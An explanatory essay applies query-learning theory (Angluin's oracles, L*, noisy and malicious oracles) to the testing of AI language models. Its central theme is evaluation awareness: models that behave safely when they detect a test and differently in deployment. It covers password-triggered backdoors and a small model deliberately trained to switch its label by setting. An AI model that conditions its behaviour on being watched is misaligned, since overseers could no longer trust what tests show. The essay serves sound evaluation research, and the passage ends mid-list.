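# Evaluation-aware models and the fixed-oracle assumption in query learning

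## What does query learning assume about the system being questioned?

Query learning is the branch of computational learning theory that studies how a learner can identify an unknown rule by asking questions about it. The learner chooses each question, a source called the oracle answers it, and researchers work out how many answers the learner needs to identify the rule. The practice is older than the theory. *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (Bshouty, 2017) opens with Robert Dorfman's 1943 work on screening American recruits for syphilis, where a single test on pooled blood shows whether anyone in the group is ill.

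People who test AI language models are in a similar position. They cannot simply read a model's behaviour off its parameters, so they send it prompts and look at what comes back. Query learning offers exact results on how much such questioning can reveal, but those results assume that the answers stay the same whether or not anyone is running a test. That assumption is safe for a blood sample or a simple computer program, but it cannot be taken for granted with current language models, which can often tell a test from real use (an ability researchers call evaluation awareness).

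### Angluin's setting

The computer scientist Dana Angluin set out the standard form of query learning in two papers, *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (1987) and *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988). In her setting, a rule unknown to the learner, called the target, sorts inputs into two kinds. The learner knows a class of candidate rules that includes the target. In Angluin's poker example, the inputs are pairs of hands, and the target picks out the pairs in which the first hand beats the second.

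In a membership query, the learner names one input, here two hands of cards, and the oracle replies yes or no to whether the first hand wins. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete rule, and the oracle either confirms that it is the target or returns a counterexample, an input on which the proposal and the target disagree. If the learner proposes that the first hand wins whenever it contains two or three cards of equal value, the oracle can reply with a pair of twos that loses to a pair of jacks. Angluin lets the oracle return any counterexample, so a learning method has to work even with the least helpful one.

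Each answer rules out some candidate rules. The rules that fit every answer so far make up the version space, and the learner has identified the target once only one rule is left.

### Eight prompts and a threshold

Suppose eight prompts are ordered from harmless to harmful, and a model answers every prompt before prompt t and refuses the rest. The threshold t can be anything from 1, where the model refuses everything, to 9, where it never refuses, so there are nine candidate rules. The tutorial *Queries Revisited* (Angluin, 2001) begins with the general case of this example, a finite class of rules over a finite set of inputs.

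A membership query here means sending one prompt and noting whether the model refuses. The learner does best to pick a prompt near the middle of the range still in doubt, so that either response removes about half of the candidates. For a model whose threshold is 8, the questioning runs like this:

| Query | Prompt sent | Model's response | Thresholds still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | answers | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 |
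| 2 | 6 | answers | 7, 8, 9 |
| 3 | 7 | answers | 8, 9 |
| 4 | 8 | refuses | 8 |

Four queries are always enough to find t. This way of halving finds seven of the nine thresholds in three queries, but no method can do this for all nine, because three yes-or-no answers have only eight possible combinations.

The learner now also knows what the model does on prompts 1, 2, 3 and 5, which it never sent, because the class of candidates includes only models with a single threshold. Eight prompts allow 256 patterns of refusals and answers, and the single-threshold assumption excludes 247 of them before the questioning starts. Without that assumption, the learner would have to send all eight prompts.

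Some classes take far more queries to learn. Angluin considers rules that each single out exactly one string of n binary digits. The oracle can keep answering no, and each no rules out at most one candidate, so the learner may need 2ⁿ − 1 queries, which is more than a million when n is 20. A model that misbehaves only when the prompt contains one secret password would be this kind of target.

Equivalence queries work on the eight prompts too. Suppose the learner proposes a threshold of 5 when the truth is 8. The proposal predicts refusals on prompts 5, 6 and 7, but the model answers them, so any of the three can be the counterexample. Even prompt 5, the least informative, shows that t is at least 6. If the learner always proposes a threshold from the middle of the version space, every counterexample rules out that threshold and everything on one side of it, so three equivalence queries are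 enough to leave one candidate. In Angluin's general version, the learner proposes the majority vote of the surviving candidates on each input, so any counterexample rules out at least half of them.

### How L* alternates the two kinds of query

When the class is infinite, finitely many membership answers are generally too few to identify the target, as *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) notes. Angluin's 1987 algorithm, L* (read "L star"), overcomes this limit by using both kinds of query. It learns regular languages, which are sets of words that a finite automaton can recognise. Such an automaton reads a word letter by letter, moves between a fixed number of states, and accepts or rejects the word according to the state in which it ends.

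The Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* present the algorithm compactly. The learner keeps a list of word beginnings, each standing for a different state of the hidden automaton, and a list of word endings that tell the states apart. If adding the same ending to two beginnings produces one accepted word and one rejected word, the beginnings must lead to different states.

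The learner extends each beginning by one letter and uses membership queries to check whether the result behaves like a beginning already on the list. If it does not, the learner has found a new state. Once no extension produces a new state, the two lists define a complete automaton, which the learner submits as an equivalence query. If it receives a counterexample, the learner uses membership queries to run a binary search along that word and find where the hypothesis goes wrong. This adds a state to one list and an ending to the other, and the learner repeats the process.

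In the notes' example, the target is the set of words in the letters a and b in which the number of b's leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The first hypothesis rejects every word, and the oracle returns bbb as a counterexample. The second hypothesis has two states but still rejects every word, so bbb can serve as the counterexample again. Membership queries then reveal the last missing state, and the third hypothesis is correct. In general, a target with m states takes at most m equivalence queries, and the number of membership queries grows only polynomially. For this four-state target, the bound is below sixty.

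In this run, the oracle supplied the word bbb in response to an equivalence query. Membership queries could easily have missed it, because a learner that tried only words of one or two letters would have seen only correct rejections and had no reason to suspect that the language contained any words.

### Test prompts and red teams as queries

In AI testing, the target is how a model responds to inputs, and the hypothesis is what the testers believe about those responses. A test prompt is a membership query about what the model does on one input, and the model's response is the answer.

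The nearest thing to an equivalence query is red teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a system fail. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) counts it among the most widely used ways of probing generative AI for undesirable behaviour. A red team usually works against a hypothesis such as "this model never gives instructions for making a weapon", and a single harmful reply is a counterexample, as in an equivalence query. But a red team cannot give the oracle's "yes". Angluin's oracle confirms a hypothesis only if no counterexample exists anywhere, whereas a red team that finds no failure has shown only that its own search, with the people, tools and time it had, found none.

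Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, studies attackers who alter an input slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong, and introduces a "local" equivalence query, which checks only the region around a known example. If that region is smaller than the attacker's reach, learning guarantees that hold for every distribution of data are impossible for a wide variety of rule classes. Algorithms with such guarantees exist when the region and the reach are equal. A real red team is weaker than this oracle because it only samples from a region that the oracle would search completely. Still, the result gives some reason to check whether a red-teaming campaign searched as far as actual attackers will.

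*Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) uses the same vocabulary but assigns the roles differently. The deployed model is the hypothesis, the behaviour people want from it is the target, and users who flag bad replies supply the counterexamples. Under the paper's definition, the environment can accept a hypothesis before it is exactly right. Approval after a red-team campaign is acceptance in this looser sense.

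### Random samples in place of an equivalence query

Angluin recognised that a human expert was unlikely to answer equivalence queries correctly, and her 1988 paper gives a substitute. The learner draws inputs at random from a distribution D, obtains the correct classification of each, and compares it with the hypothesis. Any disagreement serves as a counterexample. If there is none, the learner continues as though the oracle had answered yes.

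This costs the learner its certainty. In place of exact identification it gets a result that is "probably approximately correct", a standard that Angluin takes from Leslie Valiant. With probability greater than 1 − δ, the final hypothesis disagrees with the target on less than a share ε of the inputs, where each input counts according to its probability under D. In place of the i-th equivalence query, the learner draws this many samples, rounded up:

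q_i = (1/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

A hypothesis that is wrong on a share ε or more of D passes one random sample with probability at most 1 − ε, and passes all q_i samples with probability at most (1 − ε)^(q_i). The formula for q_i keeps this probability below δ/2ⁱ. Each new hypothesis gives the learner another chance to accept something false, so the bound has to shrink each round, and the bounds δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on add up to δ.

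With ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the first equivalence query needs 369 samples and the tenth needs 993. Tightening ε to 0.1% raises the first figure to 3,689. These are small numbers by the standards of AI testing, but the guarantee is also modest, since a disagreement rate of just under 1% could still mean nearly 10,000 failures in a million real conversations. *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise* (2023) points out that the procedure can also stop too early, when every sample happens to agree with a false hypothesis. The sample count limits how often this happens.

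Researchers already use the method on neural networks. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) describes it as a statistical test made up of random membership queries, and *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (2026) uses Angluin's count to learn automata from networks that accept or reject sequences. The second paper has to fix a distribution before sampling, and for a tester this choice matters more than calculating the count.

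The reason is that D both supplies the samples and defines what "a share ε of the inputs" means. In the eight-prompt example, a learner that believes the threshold is 6 when it is 8 is wrong about prompts 6 and 7. If those two prompts together make up 0.1% of D, all 369 samples will agree with the false belief about 69% of the time, and the learner will accept it. The guarantee still holds, because the belief is within 1% of the target when error is measured under D. But if the same two prompts make up a fifth of what users send in deployment, meaning real use of the model, the belief is wrong about a fifth of real use, and the learner cannot tell this from the 369 samples.

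The samples must come from the distribution that the tester cares about. Gourdeau states that the guarantees of this kind of learning hold for any distribution, provided that the training and test data are drawn independently from the same one. Chouldechova and colleagues make a related argument about testing in practice. They treat an attack success rate, the fraction of attacks that succeed, as an estimate of an underlying probability, and argue that this probability has a definite meaning only once someone has specified the distribution of harmful requests and the criteria for success. If one attack method has a success rate of 65% and another has a rate of 40%, those figures describe the attacks that the testers ran, and the claim that the first method is better in general needs further support.

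### What it takes for the oracle to be fixed

All the work discussed so far assumes that the oracle is reliable. Angluin writes of "a fixed set of oracles". Bshouty describes the setup more explicitly. The teacher holds a function f, the learner sends an input d, and the teacher returns f(d). He also names the teacher's honesty as an assumption in the title of his survey, and deals with dishonest teachers separately.

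The notation f(d) implicitly assumes that the answer depends only on d. This involves at least three conditions. The first is repeatability, meaning that the same question gets the same answer every time. The second is accuracy, meaning that the answer is true of the target. The third, which can be called the fixed-oracle assumption, is that the answer does not depend on who is asking or why. For an AI model, this means that it responds to a question in the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.

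Many traditional targets meet all three assumptions with almost no extra work. In *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries*, Fernando, Rubin and Gopinath (2025) learn which inputs a program accepts by running its parser, the component that reads the input, on strings the learner chooses. An ordinary parser handles a string the same way whether it comes from the learner or from anyone else.

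Language models routinely fail the repeatability condition. They usually choose each next piece of text at random from weighted options, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often models flipped between refusing a prompt and complying with it, and found an average flip rate of 19.4% at temperature 1 and 7.8% at temperature 0, where the randomness should in principle vanish. Part of the remaining variation comes from the hardware. *GYROval* (2026) reports an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab ran a large open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. When the lab used software whose calculations do not depend on how the server batches requests, all 1,000 replies were identical.

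This kind of variation is a minor problem for the theory. The tester can redefine the target as a function that gives each prompt a probability of refusal instead of a yes or no. Each run is then a draw from a fixed distribution, which the tester can estimate by repeating the prompt. If a model refuses a certain prompt nine times out of ten, a single run gives the wrong answer about its usual behaviour 10% of the time, and a majority vote over five independent runs does so less than 1% of the time. *The Instability of Safety* reports a similar improvement. One run per prompt misclassifies 7.6% of prompts, while three runs reach 95% agreement and ten or more reach 98%.

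Rare failures take more runs to detect. A majority vote usually misses them, because a model that gives a harmful reply once in fifty attempts passes the vote nearly every time. The probability of seeing at least one such reply is about 6% in three runs and 18% in ten, and it takes 149 runs to reach 95%. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) repeated fixed prompts under fixed settings, found failure rates above zero in every model it examined, and concluded that evaluations with three samples or fewer cannot establish how reliable a model is.

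Accuracy is a separate matter. A tester who sends a harmful prompt is watching the model act, which is more reliable than asking it how it would act. The response itself can therefore hardly be false, but the tester may record it wrongly. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the ideal criterion for a successful attack from the human or automatic judge used in its place. A judge that mistakes polite evasion for compliance will do so on every run, so repeating the test will only make the wrong result look more reliable. Angluin wrote that in any practical setting, errors may come from a random process or from "some consistent ignorance or bias of the informant". A separate body of theory deals with such wrong answers.

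The fixed-oracle assumption can fail while the other two conditions hold. Suppose a model refuses from prompt 4 onward when it classifies the interaction as a test, and from prompt 8 onward in deployment. A tester sends prompts 4, 2 and 3 a thousand times each, and each prompt gets the same response every time. A judge grades all 3,000 responses correctly, and the version space shrinks to t = 4, the correct threshold under test conditions. But the model answers prompts 4 through 7 in deployment, and no number of repetitions under test conditions would reveal this.

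## How does the assumption fail when a model can tell it is being tested?

A model that refuses from prompt 4 onward in tests and from prompt 8 onward in deployment follows a single rule with two inputs. Its behaviour is f(x, z), where x is the request and z is the context signal, meaning anything in the input that carries information about whether the input comes from a test or from deployment. For prompt 5, f(5, test) is a refusal and f(5, deployment) is an answer.

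As long as nobody changes the model's weights, f remains a fixed function of the whole input, and in that sense it is as stable as any of Angluin's targets. But the tester has less access to it. Angluin's learner can query the membership oracle on any input, while a tester sees f only at the values of z that occur in tests. If the tester could reproduce a real conversation exactly, including the signal, the model would respond as it does in deployment, because its response depends only on its input.

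Other formulations come close to this one. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, treat the model's responses as depending on a task x and a context c, which covers the system prompt, the available tools and the formatting. They argue that evaluation contexts "have become behavioural inputs", and that this limits what a test result can support, whatever mechanism produces the dependence. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, writes f(x) = g(x, z(x)), where x is the entire input and z(x) is the model's internal reading of it. That reading can be wrong. If the model mistakes a test for deployment, the tester sees its deployment behaviour without knowing it.

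### Missing answers or false answers

The oracle can also be described as giving false answers. Someone who cares only about deployment wants to learn the threshold 8, and the test responses to prompts 4 to 7 are wrong for that threshold. Query learning already has terms for such cases. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) treats omitted and erroneous answers together. *Efficient Multiple Constraint Acquisition* (2021) summarises the definitions: a "limited" membership query may get the reply "I don't know", while a "malicious" one may get a wrong classification. The technical term "malicious" need not imply malice. In *The Complexity of Learning Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (2018), it covers a user who misunderstands some questions as well as one who gets annoyed and answers wrongly on purpose.

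Both descriptions fit the eight-prompt model, but they call for different remedies. The obvious defence against a lying oracle is to repeat each query. *Randomly Fallible Teachers* describes a technique by Sakakibara that does this, for a setting in which each answer has an independent chance of being wrong. The errors here are not independent, so repetition only makes the tester more confident of the wrong threshold. An upper limit on the number of lies would help, but the tester cannot get one from the test responses, and in this example half of the eight answers would be lies.

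On the access reading, every test response is a true statement about f at z = test, so the tester can keep all of them but still lacks the values of f in deployment. The tester can get evidence about those values by making tests resemble real use (as *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) attempts), watching the model in deployment, or examining its internals. This situation is closer to the limited oracle than to the malicious one, because the tester knows which answers are missing.

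The access reading seems the better starting point because it identifies what the tester has not seen without requiring any view about the model's intentions. The lying reading is still a useful reminder that the missing answers may be bad in exactly the places where the visible ones are good. But even if a model chooses its test behaviour to mislead, asking it more questions in the same tests will not help.

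### Two thresholds instead of one

The eight-prompt example shows how much the tester is missing. Let the model have one threshold for tests and another for deployment, each between 1 and 9. That gives 9 × 9 = 81 candidate models. Suppose the true thresholds are 4 and 8, and the tester can only ask questions in tests:

| Test query | Prompt sent | Response | Test thresholds left | Deployment thresholds left | Candidates left |
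|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 1 to 9 | 1 to 9 | 81 |
| 1 | 4 | refuses | 1 to 4 | 1 to 9 | 36 |
| 2 | 2 | answers | 3, 4 | 1 to 9 | 18 |
| 3 | 3 | answers | 4 | 1 to 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 5 | refuses | 4 | 1 to 9 | 9 |
| 1,000 more | any | consistent with 4 | 4 | 1 to 9 | 9 |

Once three queries have fixed the test threshold, further test queries cannot shrink the version space. Nine candidates remain, ranging from a model that refuses everything in deployment to one that refuses nothing. One of the nine has the threshold 4 in both settings, so the tester cannot tell whether the model changes its behaviour at all. The test responses also don't reveal the direction of any change, since five of the candidates are more permissive in deployment and three are stricter. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) gives a reason for each direction: a model may behave well because it has detected a test, or badly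 because it has detected that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

Repeating the questions cannot expose the difference, because the responses agree perfectly, as they would if the model had a single threshold. Angluin's random sampling has the same limit. The tester could copy requests from the logs of real users, so that the distribution of x is exactly right, and still present each one in a form that looks like a test. All 369 samples from the earlier calculation would then agree with the hypothesis "refuses from prompt 4 onward". The guarantee carries over to deployment only if the pair (x, z) comes from deployment, and realistic requests supply only x. A red team could also send all eight prompts in a test without finding a counterexample, although prompts 4 to 7 are all counterexamples in deployment.

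The fixed-oracle assumption normally gets the tester past this point. If the two thresholds must be equal, only nine of the 81 candidates are possible before testing, and the test queries reduce those nine to one. A weaker assumption, that the thresholds differ by at most one step, also helps, because a test threshold of 4 then leaves only three possible deployment thresholds (3, 4 and 5). Limits on the gap between tests and deployment work in this way, but any such limit must be justified by something other than the test responses.

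The model may also distinguish more than two kinds of context. If it has separate thresholds for tests, conversations with users, and work as an automated agent, there are 729 candidates, and a complete set of test answers still leaves 81.

A tester who gets some answers from deployment has to report them separately from the test answers, because Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that an average over both settings cannot reveal the difference between them. With equal weights, a model that scores 1 in tests and 0 in deployment has the same average as a model that scores one half in both. The proof is elementary and does not show how to obtain the deployment answers.

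### Santos-Grueiro's theorem

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns this kind of argument into a general theorem. It concerns hypotheses about a model, written θ. Each hypothesis determines a policy π_θ(a | h, z), which is the probability that the model produces action a after the interaction history h when the context signal is z. A test procedure E can produce only certain histories, and these form the set H_E. The theorem has three assumptions:

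- **Finite evaluation.** The tester observes behaviour only on H_E, a finite part of all possible histories.
- **Conditional expressivity.** The hypotheses include some whose policies depend on z.
- **Latent divergence.** Two different hypotheses, θ and θ′, have policies that coincide on H_E and diverge outside it.

The conclusion is that no test procedure which produces only the histories in H_E can distinguish θ from θ′ by behaviour alone.

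The proof consists of writing down the probability of a test transcript. Let oᵢ be the tester's i-th message and aᵢ the model's reply. For a signal with finitely many possible values,

P_θ(transcript) = Σ_z P(z | E) × Π_i [ P(oᵢ | history so far) × π_θ(aᵢ | history so far, oᵢ, z) ]

The probabilities of each signal and of each message given the history depend only on the test procedure. The hypothesis affects a transcript's probability only through π_θ, and by assumption π_θ and π_θ′ are equal on every history in H_E for every signal that tests produce. Every transcript therefore has the same probability under both hypotheses, as does every score or summary computed from the transcripts, so no decision rule can tell the two hypotheses apart better than chance.

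The proof does not use conditional expressivity. Its conclusion follows from finite coverage and the assumed divergence, neither of which requires the model to recognise tests. A model that misbehaves only when it receives one secret password behaves the same as a safe model on every test that omits the password, so the theorem applies to it too. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that such pairs of hypotheses follow directly from the finite reach of testing, and says he does not intend the theorem as a universal impossibility result.

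The main effect of evaluation awareness is that a tester can no longer make up for finite coverage by testing more requests. If a model ignores the context signal, a tester who sends all eight prompts knows its behaviour on all eight, even without assuming a threshold. If the model responds to the signal, sending all eight leaves nine candidates. The proof still works in this case because it needs the two policies to agree only at the values of z that occur in tests. At other values they may differ on the same requests, so the calculation would hold even if the tests covered every possible request. The latent-divergence assumption does not quite express this, since it places the divergence on untested histories. Counting z as part of the history brings the case under the assumption, but then every real conversation that carries a deployment signal is an untested history.

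In his discussion of the theorem, Santos-Grueiro argues that more data from the same kind of test does not resolve the ambiguity. He develops this argument in a follow-up, *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026), which criticises the common view of red teaming as a search through a large but fixed space of inputs. More varied and more difficult requests widen the search over x, but they do not address z if they are as recognisable as the old ones.

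Evaluation awareness also makes undetected behaviour matter more. Behaviour triggered by a secret password does no harm if the password never occurs in deployment, but a signal that marks deployment is present in much or all of real use. Srivastava defines the condition that triggers unsafe behaviour as rare in tests and common in deployment.

The surviving candidates may not be equally plausible. A model with one threshold is simpler than a model with two, and perhaps ordinary training favours the simpler rule. The theorem does not address this, because it concerns which candidates the test data can rule out, not how likely the remaining ones are. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that good test behaviour implies deception or that testing is useless. Judging how plausible a switch is requires evidence about actual models.

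### A simulation and a small language model

Santos-Grueiro first illustrates the theorem with a simulation in which an agent has to reach a goal on a ten-by-ten grid that contains deadly lava. In all 1,000 test layouts, blue guardrails surround the bridge across the lava. In deployment, the guardrails appear half of the time, but the lava works as before. A robust agent avoids the lava in either case. A conditional agent tries to minimise its steps and uses the density of guardrails as a cue, taking the safe path when the density is above 0.9 and a risky shortcut when it is below. Each agent ran for 100,000 episodes in each setting.

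| Agent | Failure rate in tests | Failure rate in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Conditional | 0.008% | 48.381% |

In tests this amounts to eight failures for the conditional agent and nine for the other, so the conditional agent looks marginally safer. In deployment it fails in nearly half of all episodes. If those failures all occur in layouts without guardrails, it fails in about 97% of such layouts. A single test without guardrails would then probably have exposed it, although a hundred thousand tests with guardrails did not. The result follows from how Santos-Grueiro defined the agents, so it is not evidence of what real systems do, but it shows that the number of tests matters little when the cue never varies.

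The second demonstration uses a real but small language model, with about three billion parameters. Santos-Grueiro adapted it to respond to a statement in its instructions about whether it was in evaluation or deployment. It output just one of two harmless labels, "refuse" for evaluation and "comply" for deployment. With the original wording of that statement, the model chose the right label every time on requests it had not seen before. Someone who tested it only with the evaluation wording would have seen it always output "refuse".

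This partly answers the objection from simplicity. A modern language model can contain a switch of this kind, and standard training methods can produce it. But the researcher created this switch deliberately, so the demonstration leaves open how often one arises when nobody intends it.

The model's behaviour changed when Santos-Grueiro rephrased the statement about its situation while keeping the meaning. In 2,880 cases, half meant to indicate evaluation and half deployment, it chose the intended label only 459 times, or 15.9%:

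| Intended setting | "Refuse" | "Comply" | No valid label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation (1,440 cases) | 458 | 0 | 982 |
| Deployment (1,440 cases) | 501 | 1 | 938 |

Santos-Grueiro takes the drop from 100% to 15.9% to mean that in about 84% of cases the policy selected differs from the one seen under explicit signalling. The breakdown supports a narrower description, because the model produced no valid label in two thirds of the cases and picked the wrong label in only 501, about 17%. When it did produce a label, it was "refuse" 959 times out of 960, whichever setting the statement described, so the rephrasing largely stopped the model from switching between policies.

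This brittleness suggests that the model had learned to react to particular wording rather than a general concept of being tested. That partly helps testers, because a few rewordings of the instructions would have produced a lot of malformed output and revealed a problem. This method would be less likely to catch a model that infers its situation from many cues at once, and the experiment provides little evidence about such models. The experiment also used an explicit announcement as its signal, whereas the cues in real tests are usually less direct.

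### Dependence without strategy

A model can fit f(x, z) without having a goal. Santos-Grueiro distinguishes two ways behaviour can depend on the context signal. In fragile dependence, the model relies on features that happen to be common in tests, and its behaviour changes when they are missing. In strategic dependence, the model uses the signal to serve different objectives in different settings. The theorem covers both because both can produce the same test transcripts. The simulation also defines a fragile agent, which needs the guardrails to navigate and fails without them, but the paper gives no failure rates for it.

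Fragile dependence is an old problem in machine learning. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) showed that the same training process can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the training domain but very differently in deployment. Its examples come from fields such as computer vision, medical imaging and genomics, and involve models that nobody suspects of scheming. In query learning terms, the held-out data leave more than one model in the version space, and the developers pick one without knowing which. Srivastava gives a simpler example of a self-driving car whose tests include very little snow. An owner in a snowy region would make nearly every trip in conditions the tests hardly covered.

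Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish their concept from this kind of distribution shift. In ordinary distribution shift the inputs change, whereas in their concept the model responds differently to the same task because it classifies the context differently. That difference matters for diagnosis. But once z counts as part of the input, in both cases the tester has not seen the part of the function that deployment uses.

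Language models also show fragile dependence. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave 370 harmful requests to five models that are now fairly old, presenting each request in its standard wording and four others, including a paraphrase and a Chinese translation. Depending on the model, between 5% and 13% of the requests drew a safe response in the standard wording and an unsafe one in at least one other. For two of the models, they also repeated the standard wording of all 370 requests five times and found no new failures. A tester who always uses the standard wording therefore holds fixed a feature that varies in deployment, and repeating the test cannot reveal that feature's effect.

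Rewording also turned some answers into refusals. In a separate set of 250 harmless requests, between 6% and 18% were answered in the standard wording but refused in another. A model behaving well for its testers would have little reason to start refusing harmless requests when the wording became less familiar. General instability explains the pattern better, though Zhou and colleagues caution that they did not match the harmless requests to the harmful ones.

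Apparent recognition of a test can be a reaction to its format. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, examined linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read a property from a model's internal activations. A probe trained in the usual way to separate tests from real use labelled 94.5% of real user requests as tests when they were rewritten in a benchmark format, such as multiple choice. When format and context were no longer linked in the training data, the error fell to 7.2%. So the model's activations did contain information that separated tests from real use, but the standard probe had mostly detected format. The study covers one model of modest size.

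Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* when they asked 37 open models to classify prompts. Some models identified test prompts in benchmark format almost perfectly but misclassified nearly all real-use prompts in the same format. Across the experiments, a model's ability to detect tests, the changes in its behaviour and the researchers' ability to control those changes were only weakly related, and only one of fifteen correlations was significant. A model that is poor at saying whether it is being tested may therefore still behave differently in a test.

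The choice of remedy also depends on whether the dependence is fragile or strategic. If it is fragile, there is no particular reason for failures to be absent from tests, so varying the tests' format, wording and length should uncover some of them and give at least a rough idea of how many remain. A strategic model can use any cue that still distinguishes tests from deployment, so removing the multiple-choice layout achieves little if an implausible scenario reveals the test just as well. Its behaviour on a hundred varied but recognisable tests would not be a fair sample of its behaviour elsewhere. In the two-threshold example, a hundred additional consistent answers would leave the tester with the same nine candidates.

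## Do existing theories of unreliable answers cover this case?

Wrong answers became a problem as soon as people tried to use query learning in practice. Angluin and colleagues recount that Lang and Baum tried to build a recogniser of handwritten digits by asking people to classify images the learning algorithm had generated. Many of the images were blurs halfway between a 5 and a 7, people classified them inconsistently, and the attempt failed. Since the early 1990s, theorists have worked out how much a learner can still learn from an oracle whose answers are noisy, missing or adversarial.

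All of these theories give the learner some guarantee about the answers. Some assume errors occur at random, others limit the number of errors, and others supply a second source of answers that is always right. Whether the theories help with evaluation awareness depends on whether a tester has any such guarantee.

### Errors that pass and errors that persist

The mildest model is random noise, in which errors are independent and each answer is more likely to be right than wrong. Sakakibara's technique of repeating each question works here with any query-learning algorithm and requires a modest number of extra questions. Suppose the eight-prompt model has a threshold of 8, so the tester asks about prompts 4, 6, 7 and 8. Suppose also that the tester's judge misreads 10% of responses at random. If the tester asks each question once, all four readings are correct 66% of the time. Asking each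 question three times and taking the majority raises this to 89%, and asking seven times, or 28 questions in total, raises it to about 99%.

Repeating a question helps only against temporary errors. If an error is persistent, the same question gets the same wrong answer every time. Suppose the tester asks each of the four questions three times, and the only error is on prompt 8. If the error is temporary, prompt 8 produces two refusals and one answer, so the majority is right and the tester finds the threshold of 8. If the error is persistent, prompt 8 produces three answers, and the tester wrongly concludes that the threshold is 9, meaning the model never refuses. The tester has no sign of the error because the three responses to each question agree.

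Angluin and colleagues point out that persistent errors are generally harder to handle than passing ones. With passing errors, a learner that repeats a question may get two different answers, which shows that one of them is wrong. A learner can also make passing errors persistent by keeping only the first answer to each question, so any method that copes with persistent errors also copes with passing ones.

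A learner can still handle persistent errors if they fall at random, because it can compare answers to related questions. If a model answers prompts 1, 3, 4 and 5 but refuses prompt 2, the refusal must be an error, since no single threshold produces that pattern. Ron and Rubinfeld used relations between questions to learn finite automata despite high rates of random persistent error, although the learned automata are only approximately correct, as measured on uniformly random inputs.

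This kind of comparison does not help with the model that has a threshold of 4 in tests and 8 in deployment, because its four misleading responses are consistent with each other and none of them stands out.

### A fixed number of lies

In another model, the oracle may lie on any query, but at most k times in total, with no assumption about the probability of a lie. An example is the best-known version of the Rényi–Ulam game, in which one player asks yes-or-no questions to find a hidden number and the other may lie a fixed number of times. Bshouty notes that learning which one of n variables determines a function's output is equivalent to playing this game.

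If the oracle can lie only once, the tester in the eight-prompt example can ask each question twice. Two matching answers must be true, because a false pair would take two lies. If two answers disagree, the oracle has used its lie, so the tester asks that question a third time and can trust that answer and all later ones. This takes at most nine questions, compared with four when the oracle never lies. Five questions are not enough to distinguish all nine thresholds. For each threshold, the oracle could tell the truth throughout or lie on any one of the five questions, which makes 54 possibilities in total, but five yes-or-no answers have only 32 combinations.

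The calculation changes if the model gives the same false answer every time it gets a particular prompt. A model with a threshold of 4 and a false answer on prompt 4 looks exactly like a model with a threshold of 5. If the answers to all eight prompts fit a threshold of 5 exactly, a tester who allows for one persistent error still has three candidates (4, 5 and 6), and more membership queries cannot separate them.

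The number of prompts on which two thresholds disagree is the distance between them. The earlier assumption that a model's test and deployment thresholds differ by at most one step is therefore equivalent to allowing at most one persistent error. With thresholds of 4 and 8, there are four errors. A tester who somehow knew that there were at most four, and had seen a test threshold of 4, could rule out only a deployment threshold of 9. A limit on errors is useful only when it is small compared with the number of possible questions.

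### Limited and malicious oracles

Angluin and colleagues introduced two models of unreliable oracles. A limited oracle replies "I don't know" on some inputs, and a malicious oracle answers some inputs wrongly. In both models, an adversary chooses these inputs, and repeating a query does not remove the failure. A parameter L limits the number of failing inputs plus their combined length. If all inputs have the same length, a limit ℓ on the number of failing inputs is enough. A learning method counts as efficient if its running time is polynomial in L and the usual measures of size.

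With a malicious oracle, answers to equivalence queries are still truthful, so every counterexample is genuine. This helps the learner a lot. The tester who cannot decide between thresholds 4, 5 and 6 with any number of membership queries can settle the question with one equivalence query, by proposing 5. If the true threshold is 4, the oracle has to return prompt 4. If it is 6, the oracle has to return prompt 5, and if it is 5, the oracle confirms the proposal.

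The number of queries needed depends heavily on whether the oracle marks the inputs it cannot answer. Monotone DNF formulas are rules such as "refuse if the request has features A and B, or features C, D and E", which combine n yes-or-no features into m conditions without using "not". With a limited oracle that fails on ℓ inputs, n(m + ℓ) membership queries and m + ℓ + 1 equivalence queries are enough to learn such a rule. For 20 features, five conditions and ten failing inputs, that is 300 membership queries and 16 equivalence queries.

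If the same ten inputs get false answers instead, the upper bounds in the paper's proof come to about 43,000 membership queries and 216 equivalence queries. Angluin and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could come closer to the query count for the limited oracle. They also construct a class of rules for which the number of queries must grow exponentially with the number of wrong answers.

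Their most general result covers many classes at once. It applies to any class that a learner can learn efficiently from truthful answers, provided that changing the classification of a few inputs gives a rule that still belongs to the class and is not much larger. The learner can then cope with a malicious oracle as well:

1. It runs the ordinary algorithm and keeps every counterexample it receives.
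2. If a counterexample contradicts an earlier membership answer, that answer must have been false.
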